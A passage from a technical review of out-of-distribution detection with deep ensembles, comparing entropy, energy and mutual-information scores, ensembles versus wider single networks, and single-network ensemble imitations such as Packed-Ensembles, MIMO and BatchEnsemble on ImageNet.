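On Near-ImageNet-200, energy was the worst score for a single network. Its AUROC was 76.0%, compared with 78.2% for single-network entropy and 79.7% for ensemble entropy. Averaging energy over five networks raised its AUROC to 77.6%, which was still below that of single-network entropy. No score worked well at the usual threshold, where each accepted at least 80% of these images as in-distribution.

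Xia and Bouganis do not explain the reversal, but one possible reason is that an unfamiliar animal can resemble several known ones, so its image can produce large logits for several classes, which lowers its energy. For example, a three-class network might produce the logits 10, 10 and 0 for such an image and 10, 0 and 0 for a familiar one. The entropies are about 0.693 and 0.001, so entropy correctly marks the unfamiliar image as more suspicious. The energies are −10.69 and −10.00, so energy wrongly marks the familiar image as more suspicious.

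The single network's overall lead over ensemble entropy is also fragile, because it comes from Colorectal and Noise, the two sets on which energy improved most on entropy. Without them, ensemble entropy would have a mean AUROC 0.9 points higher than single-network energy. A user who expects unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs has little reason to give microscope images and random pixels two ninths of the weight. On FPR@95, however, single-network energy beat ensemble entropy on every set except Near-ImageNet-200.

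When both use the same score, the ensemble's advantage over a single network is more consistent. Averaging energy over the members raised AUROC on all nine sets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. On six sets, the gain was larger than two standard deviations of the single-network results. Ensemble entropy also beat single-network entropy on all nine, by 1.4 to 3.3 points. Xia and Bouganis tested only one ensemble, so how much results vary between ensembles is unknown.

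### Why mutual information fails

Mutual information did worse than the entropy of one network, even though it uses all five. On iNaturalist it accepted 90.1% of OOD images, compared with 59.2% for single-network entropy, and on Colorectal 88.7%, compared with 41.1%. Random guessing would accept 95%.

These results contradict the common intuition that the members of an ensemble disagree most about unfamiliar images. According to Xia and Bouganis, researchers usually demonstrate this effect on low-dimensional toy data. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), which Xia and Bouganis cite for this intuition, had already noted that total uncertainty (the members' own uncertainty plus their disagreement) sometimes detects OOD images better than disagreement alone.

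The earlier example with two members and two classes shows how mutual information can flag the wrong image. Suppose both members give the two classes equal probability on an unfamiliar image, but confidently predict different classes for a difficult image of a known class. The ensemble entropy is the same for both images, but the mutual information is positive only for the image of the known class.

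Mutual information can rank the two images incorrectly even when the members disagree less. If the members instead predict (0.95, 0.05) and (0.70, 0.30) for the familiar image, its ensemble entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.464 and its mutual information from 0.368 to 0.059. Entropy now correctly ranks the unfamiliar image as more uncertain, while mutual information still ranks the familiar one higher.

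Xia and Bouganis argue that this is what happens on most of their test sets. OOD images tend to make each member uncertain, and members that spread their probabilities over many classes cannot disagree strongly. Mutual information therefore fails because average entropy works well. (One sentence in the paper describes average entropy as much lower on OOD images, but this must be a slip, since its AUROC of 88.1% means that it is usually higher.)

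The entropy decomposition makes the limit precise. Ensemble entropy cannot exceed $\log K$ for $K$ classes, and the mutual information of $M$ members cannot exceed $\log M$, so

$$\text{MI} \le \min\left(\log M,\; \log K - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)\right)$$

With five members and 200 classes, mutual information is at most 1.61, while average entropy can reach 5.30. Their sum, the ensemble entropy, also cannot exceed 5.30, so mutual information is limited to 5.30 minus the average entropy. This limit is below 1.61 only when average entropy exceeds 3.69, so it directly restricts only very uncertain images. The difference in range is consistent with Xia and Bouganis's finding that mutual information varied much less than average entropy, which therefore largely determined the ensemble entropy.

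They also checked whether disagreement, measured by mutual information, adds information once average entropy is known. Among images with similar average entropy, mutual information was distributed in much the same way for ID and OOD images. It was slightly higher for Textures, where adding it to average entropy, which gives ensemble entropy, lowered FPR@95 from 48.0% to 44.9%. On iNaturalist, adding it raised FPR@95 from 52.3% to 57.2%.

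### When disagreement helps

The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information had the highest AUROC, 79.4%, although ensemble entropy reached 79.2% and averaged energy had a lower FPR@95. Xia and Bouganis suggest that images selected to fool one ResNet-50 also made their own networks more confident, which allowed for more disagreement between them. Two networks can each assign high confidence to a different class, and entropy computed for each network separately doesn't measure this disagreement.

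In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) found a similar pattern with ten ResNet-50s trained on all 1,000 classes. They measured disagreement by reverse mutual information, which swaps the two distributions in the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They tested ImageNet-O and three sets that show known classes. One of those three, ImageNet-A, contains photographs so difficult that one network labelled only 4.4% correctly. The table gives AUROC in percent.

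| OOD set | Entropy, one network | Ensemble entropy | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 50.7 | 54.6 | 62.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 85.8 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 83.0 | 86.1 | 84.1 |

Disagreement was the better score only on ImageNet-O, by 8.1 points. Ensemble entropy was better on the other three sets, although disagreement still outperformed a single network on two of them.

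A translation experiment supports the explanation that disagreement is most useful when the networks are confident on OOD inputs. Ryabinin and colleagues also trained ten networks to translate English into German and gave them German sentences as OOD inputs. Ensemble entropy had an AUROC of only 39.5%, so the networks were usually more certain about the German sentences than the English ones. Reverse mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks, reached 82.4%.

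Mutual information can also help in less extreme cases. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), an ensemble of five networks trained on the records of intensive-care patients detected the records of newborns with an AUROC of 75.2% using mutual information and 70.1% using MSP. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) calls mutual information the more informative score for separating CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images.

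Two other works seem to favour mutual information on ImageNet itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information detected ImageNet-O images better than two other measures did. But all three measure epistemic uncertainty, so this does not show that mutual information beats entropy.

The results in *probly* (2026) are harder to reconcile with those of Xia and Bouganis. With ResNet-50 and ImageNet as the ID data, a deep ensemble scored by epistemic uncertainty clearly outperformed the single-network baseline. Differences in the epistemic measure, the baseline's score or the test sets might explain the conflict. Whether disagreement scores fail may therefore depend partly on the set-up, though these scores also showed weaknesses in UIMNET and in the benchmark of Mucsányi and colleagues.

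### An ensemble as a group of detectors

If disagreement is a poor OOD signal, an ensemble's advantage must come from something else. Xia and Bouganis propose that each member is a separate OOD detector with its own errors. If one network scores an unfamiliar bird too low while the other four score it high, averaging the scores can correct the mistake.

The result for average entropy supports this explanation. Average entropy is the mean of the five networks' individual entropy scores, so it doesn't measure disagreement between them, yet it raised the mean AUROC from 86.0% to 88.1%, nearly as much as ensemble entropy did. Diversity still matters, but it helps because the networks make different detection errors, which they can do even if their predicted classes differ no more on OOD images than on ID images.

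The explanation also suggests that averaging should improve other scores, so Xia and Bouganis tried energy. They expect a similar gain for any score that beats entropy on a single network.

### What Jensen's inequality proves

Xia and Bouganis support their explanation with a mathematical argument. Let $U_m(x)$ be the uncertainty score from member $m$. They convert it into a probability that the image is OOD, using constants $a$ and $b$ that keep the result between 0 and 1:

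$$P_m(\text{OOD} \mid x) = a\,U_m(x) + b, \qquad P_m(\text{ID} \mid x) = 1 - P_m(\text{OOD} \mid x)$$

Because this conversion is linear, averaging the scores is the same as averaging the probabilities. Let $s$ be the correct answer for the image, either ID or OOD. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to $s$. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, and the negative logarithm is convex, so

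$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P_m(s \mid x)\right) \le -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log P_m(s \mid x)$$

The averaged detector's log loss is therefore never higher than the members' average log loss, on any image or test set. This does not imply that the averaged detector beats the best member, nor does it directly imply anything about AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks images.

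A small example shows that the two can move in opposite directions. It has one ID image, three OOD images and two ensemble members whose scores are already probabilities of being OOD.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| OOD image A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| OOD image B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| OOD image C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Mean log loss | 1.004 | 1.004 | 0.826 |
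| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Each member ranks two of the three OOD images above the ID image, but the members misrank different images. Averaging lowers the log loss, as the inequality guarantees, but halves the AUROC. The wrong rankings have large margins and the correct ones have narrow margins, so the wrong rankings outweigh the correct ones in the average.

Research on other ensembles confirms the distinction. *To tune or not to tune the number of trees* (Probst and Boulesteix, 2017) proved that adding decision trees to a random forest cannot worsen the expected log loss but can lower the AUROC. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) generalised the first result, showing that adding members always helps on average if and only if the loss is convex. Classification error is not convex, and the paper showed that, under certain conditions, larger ensembles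 eventually improve where the prediction they converge to is correct and get worse where it is wrong.

Similar reasoning explains why averaging usually raises AUROC. If the difference between an OOD image's score and an ID image's score is normally distributed across networks with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a single network ranks the pair correctly 84% of the time. Averaging five networks raises this to 99% if they vary independently. If the mean difference is −1 instead, averaging lowers the share of correct rankings from 16% to 1%. Averaging therefore helps overall when networks tend to rank most pairs correctly, but it cannot correct mistakes that most networks share. Shared mistakes may be why the observed gains were only about two points.

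Averaging is not guaranteed to improve FPR@95 either. On Noise, the averaged energy score accepted 41.1% of OOD images, compared with a mean of 38.4% for the single networks. The difference may be due to chance, since two standard deviations of the single-network results was 23.3 percentage points.

### Averaging before or after scoring

Xia and Bouganis averaged the energies of the members, while Fang and colleagues averaged the logits and computed one energy from the result. When the members favour different classes, averaging the logits first gives a higher energy, so the image looks more out-of-distribution. For example, if two members produce the logits (10, 0) and (0, 10), each has an energy of about −10, and so does the average of their energies. Their average logits are (5, 5), which give an energy of −5.69.

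Fang and colleagues compared their procedure with ZODE. ZODE converts each member's score into a p-value, which measures how unusual the score would be for an ID image, and then combines the p-values. The table gives the mean, in percent, over their four OOD sets for ensembles of four DenseNet-121 networks.

| Score | Procedure | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Average the logits first | 89.01 | 50.59 |
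| Energy | Combine p-values | 88.65 | 56.79 |
| MSP | Average the logits first | 83.75 | 64.08 |
| MSP | Combine p-values | 84.67 | 66.10 |

For energy, averaging the logits was better than combining p-values on both metrics. Combining p-values raised AUROC by about two points over a single network but left FPR@95 at about 56%, roughly the single-network level. For MSP, which procedure was better depended on the metric. Fang and colleagues suggest that logits and features carry more information than the scores computed from them, which would be a reason to average before scoring. They did not test a simple average of the energies, so it cannot be compared with averaging logits from their results.

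## One larger network against an ensemble of smaller ones

The ensemble that Xia and Bouganis tested was better than its members at both detecting new classes and classifying familiar images. Better detection might simply come with higher accuracy, which a larger single network can also provide. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an ensemble offers anything that a single network of similar accuracy does not.

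The study uses two collections of classifiers. The ImageNet collection has 78 existing networks, each with a different architecture, and 15 more networks trained with five seeds each for ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and AlexNet, an early and much less accurate convolutional network. The CIFAR-10 collection has 137 existing networks and another ten architectures with five seeds each. The study's deep ensembles combine networks that differ only in their seeds, and its mixed ensembles combine different architectures with similar accuracy.

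### Disagreement among equally uncertain images

Members of an ensemble usually disagree more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. The extra disagreement could arise because each member tends to be less certain on shifted images, which leaves more room to disagree, or it could be a response to the shift itself, as researchers have often concluded. Abe and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing ordinary and shifted images on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain.

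They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ over $K$ classes by

$$Q(p) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2$$

This is the chance that two labels drawn independently from $p$ differ. It is zero for a fully confident prediction. For each class, the average squared probability across the $M$ members equals the square of the average probability plus the variance. Summing over classes gives a decomposition much like the one for entropy:

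$$\underbrace{Q(\bar p)}_{\text{ensemble uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} Q(p_m)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_{m,k} - \bar p_k)^2}_{\text{variance (disagreement)}}$$

If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the ensemble uncertainty is 0.50, of which 0.18 is average member uncertainty and 0.32 is variance.

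An ensemble's average disagreement can rise under shift because more of the images are difficult. Suppose the variance is 0.02 on every clear image and 0.10 on every difficult one, whether or not the image is shifted. If 20% of the ordinary images and 50% of the shifted images are difficult, the average variance is 0.036 on the ordinary set and 0.060 on the shifted set.

The ImageNet results fit this pattern. The predictions of five AlexNets varied more on ImageNetV2, the recollected test set, than on the original validation images. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, the expected variance differed by only about 1% overall between the two sets. Ensembles of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 networks showed no considerable increase either, and using mutual information instead of variance gave the same result. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a few combinations of network and artificial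 corruption showed sizeable increases, but not consistently.

The test can detect a difference where one exists. Abe and colleagues also applied it to a Gaussian process, an exact Bayesian model, fitted to 25 points between 0 and 5. The model's variance was much higher for inputs between −5 and 0 than for inputs near the training points, even at equal noise levels. The ensembles did not behave this way.

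The result has a direct consequence for detection. Let $a$ be an image's average member uncertainty and $v$ its variance. If $v$ has the same distribution for ID and OOD images at every value of $a$, then

$$\frac{P_{\text{OOD}}(a, v)}{P_{\text{ID}}(a, v)} = \frac{P_{\text{OOD}}(a)\,P(v \mid a)}{P_{\text{ID}}(a)\,P(v \mid a)} = \frac{P_{\text{OOD}}(a)}{P_{\text{ID}}(a)}$$

The best possible detector based on these two numbers ranks images by this ratio, so it would ignore the variance entirely.

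The other networks still contribute, because $a$ is an average over all the members. Xia and Bouganis found a similar pattern on novel-class images and attributed the ensemble's advantage to this averaging. Abe and colleagues asked whether one larger network could provide the same advantage.

### A wider network with the same accuracy

Their argument for a larger network starts from the Brier score, the squared distance between a prediction and the correct answer:

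$$B(p, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y])^2$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. For any image, the members' average Brier score minus the ensemble's Brier score equals the variance. In the two-member example, if the first class is correct, the members score 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82. The ensemble scores 0.50, which is 0.32 below that average, and 0.32 is the variance.

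Disagreement therefore measures how much ensembling improves the prediction for an image. If a larger network improves on the same images by similar amounts, disagreement also indicates where extra capacity would help. To test this, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider version of the architecture. The ensemble and the wide network had nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 (94.26% and 94.28%) and on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of its test set (86.10% and 86.26%).

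For each image, Abe and colleagues computed how much a larger network and an ensemble each improved the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is unavoidable, since both alternatives have more room to improve on images where the ResNet-18 did badly. They therefore also compared pairs of single networks and pairs of ensembles with roughly matched performance. They found no statistically significant difference between these pairs and the pair of one network and one ensemble, although this does not prove that the improvements are the same.

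A single network can also express an ensemble's total uncertainty. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and a single network that predicts (0.5, 0.5) has the same entropy. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that someone who will eventually pick one member has reason to worry about disagreement, but for someone who always uses the average, the disagreement becomes part of that average's entropy.

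A single network matched to an ensemble by accuracy may be larger than the whole ensemble. Quadrupling a convolutional layer's input and output channels multiplies its weights by about 16, whereas four copies of a network have only four times as many weights as one. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that such a network is not always easy to train, and they still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a model.

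### Accuracy under shift and effective robustness

Ensembles usually classify shifted images more accurately than their members do, but models that do better on in-distribution images generally do better on shifted ones too. Abe and colleagues therefore tested whether ensembles have effective robustness, which means performing better under shift than in-distribution performance predicts.

Suppose single networks with an error of 24% on ImageNet typically have an error of 36% on ImageNetV2, and those with 22% typically have 34%. An ensemble that reduces the ImageNet error from 24% to 22% is effectively robust only if its ImageNetV2 error is below 34%. Otherwise, it does no better on ImageNetV2 than a typical single network with the same ImageNet error.

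The team plotted ImageNetV2 performance against ImageNet performance for 93 single networks and 274 ensembles. Most of the ensembles combined different architectures, since the three architectures trained with several seeds supplied only five ensembles each. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in ImageNetV2 performance explained by a straight-line fit on ImageNet performance.

| Metric | Single networks | Ensembles | All models |
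|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Log loss | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| Brier score | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| Calibration error | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.111 |

For the first three metrics, one line through all the models fits about as well as separate lines for single networks and ensembles. The ensembles' better performance on ImageNetV2 was about what one would expect from a single network that did equally well on ImageNet.

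The evidence on calibration is weaker. Abe and colleagues measured the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, because the ordinary expected calibration error on ID images had little relationship to the error on shifted images. Even with this measure, ImageNet networks fell into two groups depending on their architecture, so there was no single trend to compare ensembles against. They could conclude only that ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks with similar ID calibration. On CIFAR-10.1, ensembles showed some effective robustness on the ordinary calibration error.

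The team also tested four types of corruption from ImageNet-C. Under strong corruption, the results for single networks sometimes departed from a straight line, but they still overlapped heavily with the results for ensembles. Monte Carlo dropout and MIMO, which imitate an ensemble within one network, were not effectively robust either.

All these images belong to known classes, since accuracy, log loss and the Brier score require a correct label. Classification performance does not determine how well a model detects new classes, because scoring images by energy instead of entropy, for example, can change a network's AUROC without changing its accuracy. In addition, the closely matched comparison between an ensemble and a wider network used CIFAR-10, not ImageNet. The study therefore gives good reason to expect a larger network to match an ensemble's accuracy under shift, but does not show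 whether it would detect new classes as well.

### Why an ensemble can resemble a wider network

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of the equivalence for random feature models. These simpler models compute many random functions of the input and learn only how to weight them. A model with more features than training examples can fit the training data exactly. Dern and colleagues showed that averaging infinitely many such models gives the same prediction for every input as one infinitely wide model.

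Another comparison keeps the total number of features the same, with either $M$ models of $D$ features each or a single model of $MD$ features. The variance of one model's predictions is roughly inversely proportional to its number of features. Averaging $M$ independent models divides their variance by $M$, so both options have a variance roughly proportional to $1/(MD)$ and should make similar errors. Experiments with small neural networks that predict house prices showed the same pattern.

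Since the average of these models is the infinitely wide model, their variance is the expected squared difference between a finite model and the infinitely wide one. It measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity, as Abe and colleagues had suggested. In general, this is not a standard measure of uncertainty. The exception is a model whose features follow a Gaussian distribution, for which the variance at input $x$ is

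$$V(x) = \frac{c \; r(x)}{D - N - 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $r(x)$ is the uncertainty that a Gaussian process would assign to $x$, and $c$ does not depend on $x$ or $D$. With 1,000 training examples, increasing the number of features from 2,001 to 11,001 makes the variance ten times smaller for every input. The order of the inputs stays the same, so a detector based on this variance would keep the same AUROC.

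These proofs concern regression with squared error. An ImageNet network learns its features and turns its outputs into probabilities, so the equivalence may hold only approximately, if at all.

### Random seeds and limited data

Jain and Bates gave a more favourable account of disagreement. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025), they asked how much of a model's uncertainty comes from the particular training images and how much from the random seed. They used a bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by giving the existing training images random weights. For each reweighted training set $D$, they trained networks with several seeds $s$. If $p_{D,s}$ is the prediction of one such network, the total mutual information has two parts:

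$$I_{\text{data}} = H\big(\mathbb{E}_{D,s}\,[p_{D,s}]\big) - \mathbb{E}_D\, H\big(\mathbb{E}_s\,[p_{D,s}]\big)$$

$$I_{\text{seeds}} = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[H\big(\mathbb{E}_s\,[p_{D,s}]\big) - \mathbb{E}_s\, H(p_{D,s})\Big]$$

The first part measures how much the predictions change with the training data after averaging over seeds. The second measures how much models trained on the same data with different seeds disagree, averaged over the reweighted training sets. An ordinary deep ensemble measures almost the same disagreement, but on the original training set.

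For ImageNet, Jain and Bates used 20 ResNet-18 networks, four for the original data and four for each of four reweighted versions. The data component of the uncertainty was on average half as large as the seed component, so seeds accounted for about two thirds of the total. The disagreement of the ordinary ensemble was about 0.91 times the seed component, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.87 across images. An ensemble therefore captured most of the uncertainty that the bootstrap measured, even though all its members had the same training data.

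This is compatible with the results of Abe and colleagues. Disagreement between members can estimate the bootstrap's mutual information well and still add little to average member uncertainty for recognising shifted images, which Jain and Bates did not test. Their proof that the bootstrap approaches the true Bayesian value also assumes unlimited data and a correctly specified model with identifiable parameters. They acknowledge that correct specification and identifiability are doubtful for deep networks.

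*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) treats the dependence on seeds as a weakness. It proves that, under certain assumptions, disagreement between ensemble members tends to zero as training continues, however many members there are. Longer training adds no data, so the uncertainty due to limited data does not change. If the training objective leaves some predictions undetermined, disagreement instead reflects the random starting weights. In one setting the paper analyses, doubling the scale of those weights would quadruple the disagreement.

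### Shrinking disagreement in large models

If a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, several large networks should disagree less than several small ones. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) first demonstrated the effect with explicit ensembles. Suppose two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and two predict (0.1, 0.9). The mutual information between the four is 0.368. If the networks are instead averaged in pairs, with one of each kind in each pair, both pairs predict (0.5, 0.5). The mutual information between the pairs is then zero, because all the disagreement is within them.

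Kirsch then divided 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups and measured the disagreement between the groups' average predictions. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, disagreement on photographs of house numbers shrank, and the AUROC for detecting them fell modestly. Part of this effect may come from having fewer groups, because mutual information, the measure of disagreement, cannot exceed $\log 2$ for two groups. For 24 separate networks the limit is $\log 10$, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

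In a further experiment, Kirsch varied the width of the networks, training ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and using Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) as the OOD set. The table gives the mean mutual information on each set and the AUROC.

| Width | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
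| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

The gap in disagreement between clothing and digits fell from 0.188 to 0.100, but detection improved slightly. Disagreement fell by about half on clothing and about three quarters on digits, so clothing stood out more in relative terms. A threshold chosen for the narrow networks would no longer suit the wide ones, but the ranking of images was no worse. This may not hold for harder data. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) used similar networks and found that detection became significantly worse on CIFAR-10.

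Kirsch suggests that wide networks act as implicit ensembles because their layers average over many units. As evidence, he selected ten different parts of one wide MNIST network and found that they disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. However, the selection procedure rewarded differences between the parts, so some disagreement was to be expected. The ten parts together were also worse than the original network at detecting clothing images by entropy. Kirsch presents implicit ensembling as a hypothesis and says other explanations are possible.

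Larger networks are often more confident, which could be a contributing factor. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) argues that when average member uncertainty is low, some levels of disagreement are impossible. For example, two completely confident members can only have a mutual information of zero, if they agree, or 0.693, if they disagree.

For ImageNet, Kirsch split single pretrained networks into parts instead of comparing ensembles of different widths. A ResNet normally averages its features over a grid of image regions before classifying. Without this step, it makes a separate prediction for each region. Kirsch used the disagreement between these predictions as an uncertainty score to choose which ImageNetV2 images to leave unlabeled, with mixed results. The experiment did not include images from novel classes, so it does not show whether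 disagreement becomes a worse detector as ImageNet networks grow.

Research on language models suggests that disagreement among ensemble members may still matter as models grow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides the error that better models could remove into a part that ensembling removes and a part that it does not. Both shrink as models grow, but the first shrinks more slowly, so disagreement can account for a larger share of the remaining avoidable error even as it decreases.

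### Training the members to disagree

The ensembles in these experiments got their variety from random seeds or different architectures. Training can also encourage disagreement directly, but *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) studied nearly 600 ensembles and found that this often makes ensembles of large networks worse at classification. Discouraging disagreement was often harmless. The paper recommends combining stronger networks, even if they are less diverse.

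In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues obtained better results by concentrating the disagreement on difficult training images. They trained several versions of the last two layers of a vision transformer pretrained on the full ImageNet database. An added loss encouraged pairs of members to predict different classes, with more weight on images that the ensemble found hard. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs of known classes, accuracy rose from 37.9% for one network to 43.0% for five members and 50.6% for fifty. Fifty members without the added loss reached only 38.8%, so ensemble size alone does not explain the gain. Establishing effective robustness would also require comparing these results with the trend for single networks.

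Rubinstein and colleagues also used the disagreement to detect OOD images. Apart from a constant factor, their score adds up the highest probability that any member gives to each class:

$$U_{\text{PDS}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_m \, p_{m,k}$$

The score equals 1 if all members make the same prediction, and $M$ if they confidently choose $M$ different classes. They report that it outperformed many other detectors on ImageNet-C and on the novel-class sets OpenImage-O and iNaturalist. Disagreement may therefore help detect new classes when members are trained to disagree, even though it failed in ordinary ensembles.

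In the ensemble that best detected corrupted images, however, the five members predicted five different classes even for ordinary validation images. The average score was 3.98 on those images, 4.16 on mildly corrupted images and 4.46 on severely corrupted ones. Rubinstein and colleagues describe the ensembles for corrupted and novel-class images as the ones that performed best at detection on the respective test sets. If they chose the training settings this way, the results are optimistic for a user who does not know which kind of shift to expect.

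## Vision transformers and single networks that imitate an ensemble

The ensemble members in Rubinstein and colleagues' method share one network body, as the heads of a shallow ensemble do. Other methods also produce several predictions from one network, but let the members differ from the early layers on. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these methods, Packed-Ensembles and MIMO, with a vision transformer on ImageNet. Most of the detailed evidence on a third, BatchEnsemble, comes from smaller datasets.

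### Three ways to get several predictions from one network

A Packed-Ensemble divides one network into $M$ smaller networks that run in parallel. It multiplies the width of every layer by a factor $\alpha$, splits each layer's features into $M$ equal groups, and removes all connections between groups. Each smaller network produces its own logits, and the final prediction is the average of their probabilities.

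A layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs normally has $n^2$ weights. In the packed version, each group has $\alpha n / M$ inputs and outputs, so the total is

$$M \left(\frac{\alpha n}{M}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha^2}{M} \, n^2$$

With $M = 4$ and $\alpha = 2$, a layer of 100 features grows to 200 and splits into four groups of 50. It still has 10,000 weights, a quarter of what four separate networks need. With $\alpha = 4$, each group has the full 100 features, and the layer needs as many weights as four separate networks.

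MIMO, short for "multi-input multi-output", stacks $M$ different images into a single input, like extra colour channels. The network ends in $M$ heads, and each must predict the label of the image at its own position in the stack. The other images contain no information about that label, so training pushes each head to rely on its own image, and $M$ partly separate paths form within the same layers. At test time, the user supplies $M$ copies of one image and averages the heads' predictions. Each additional image enlarges only the first and last layers, adding about 1.4 million weights to the 86.6 million in ViT-B/16. However, the paths must share the capacity of all the layers in between.

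In BatchEnsemble, the members share one weight matrix $W$ per layer. Member $i$ also has two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$, which rescale the shared weights:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top, \qquad W_i x = r_i \circ \big(W (s_i \circ x)\big)$$

Here $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The second form shows that each member rescales the inputs, applies the shared weights and rescales the outputs. A layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs needs $mn + M(m+n)$ weights instead of $Mmn$. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, as in ViT-B/16, four members need 2.37 million weights instead of 9.44 million.

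BatchEnsemble can process copies of the image for all members in one batch, but each member still needs its own multiplications. Lafage and colleagues counted the operations for four-member versions of a network that classifies time series. The table shows their counts for one dataset and the number of weights implied by each design, both relative to one ordinary network.

| Method | What the members share | Weights | Operations |
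|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Nothing | 4 | 4.0 |
| Packed-Ensemble, $\alpha = 2$ | Nothing, but each member is smaller | About 1 | 1.0 |
| MIMO | All layers between the first and last | Slightly above 1 | 1.0 |
| BatchEnsemble | The large weight matrices | Slightly above 1 | 4.0 |

BatchEnsemble therefore saves storage but not arithmetic.

### Results on ImageNet

For the ImageNet benchmark, Lafage and colleagues trained ViT-B/16, which cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They pretrained it on 13.2 million images in 19,167 classes from the full ImageNet database, then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned it on the standard 1,000 classes. They ran the whole procedure three times with different seeds to produce the three members of the deep ensemble. These members are more independent than those of Mucsányi and colleagues, which appear to have started from the same trained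 weights.

The OOD images come from the near-OOD and far-OOD groups of *OpenOOD v1.5*. All values are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | False alarms, near | False alarms, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80.67 | 77.96 | 90.75 | 63.08 | 37.92 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 82.19 | 78.76 | 92.05 | 61.69 | 33.05 |
| Packed-Ensemble | 79.23 | 76.38 | 89.84 | 65.59 | 38.60 |
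| MIMO | 80.59 | 78.05 | 89.13 | 62.84 | 42.34 |

The paper labels the last two columns FPR95. Torch-Uncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.routines.classification* treats OOD as the positive class, so the values appear to be shares of ID images flagged as OOD and are not comparable with FPR@95 as defined earlier.

The ensemble was better than the ordinary network on every measure, but its lead in AUROC was only 0.8 percentage points on near-OOD images and 1.3 on far-OOD images. Lafage and colleagues report no spread between runs for this benchmark, although they trained three networks. In UIMNET, single networks that differed only in parts irrelevant to the score varied by 1.0 point, so the near-OOD lead could be due to chance.

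The paper also does not name the detection score. Torch-Uncertainty's default is the MSP of the averaged prediction, so the team probably used that. If so, the benchmark does not show how the ensemble compares with a single network that uses a stronger score, such as energy. Another of the library's scores, "entropy", is documented as the entropy of the averaged prediction, but the code computes the average of the members' entropies.

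Pretraining on the full ImageNet database may have made the near-OOD test easier, because that database includes the classes in SSB-hard. This affects the ordinary network and the ensemble alike, so it matters more when comparing either of them with networks trained only on the standard 1,000 classes.

The Packed-Ensemble did worse than the ordinary network on all five measures, possibly because its members were too small. Lafage and colleagues suggest this explanation for a separate test on driving scenes, where a Packed-Ensemble also did worse than a deep ensemble with four times as many weights. They do not state the number or size of the members in the transformer version.

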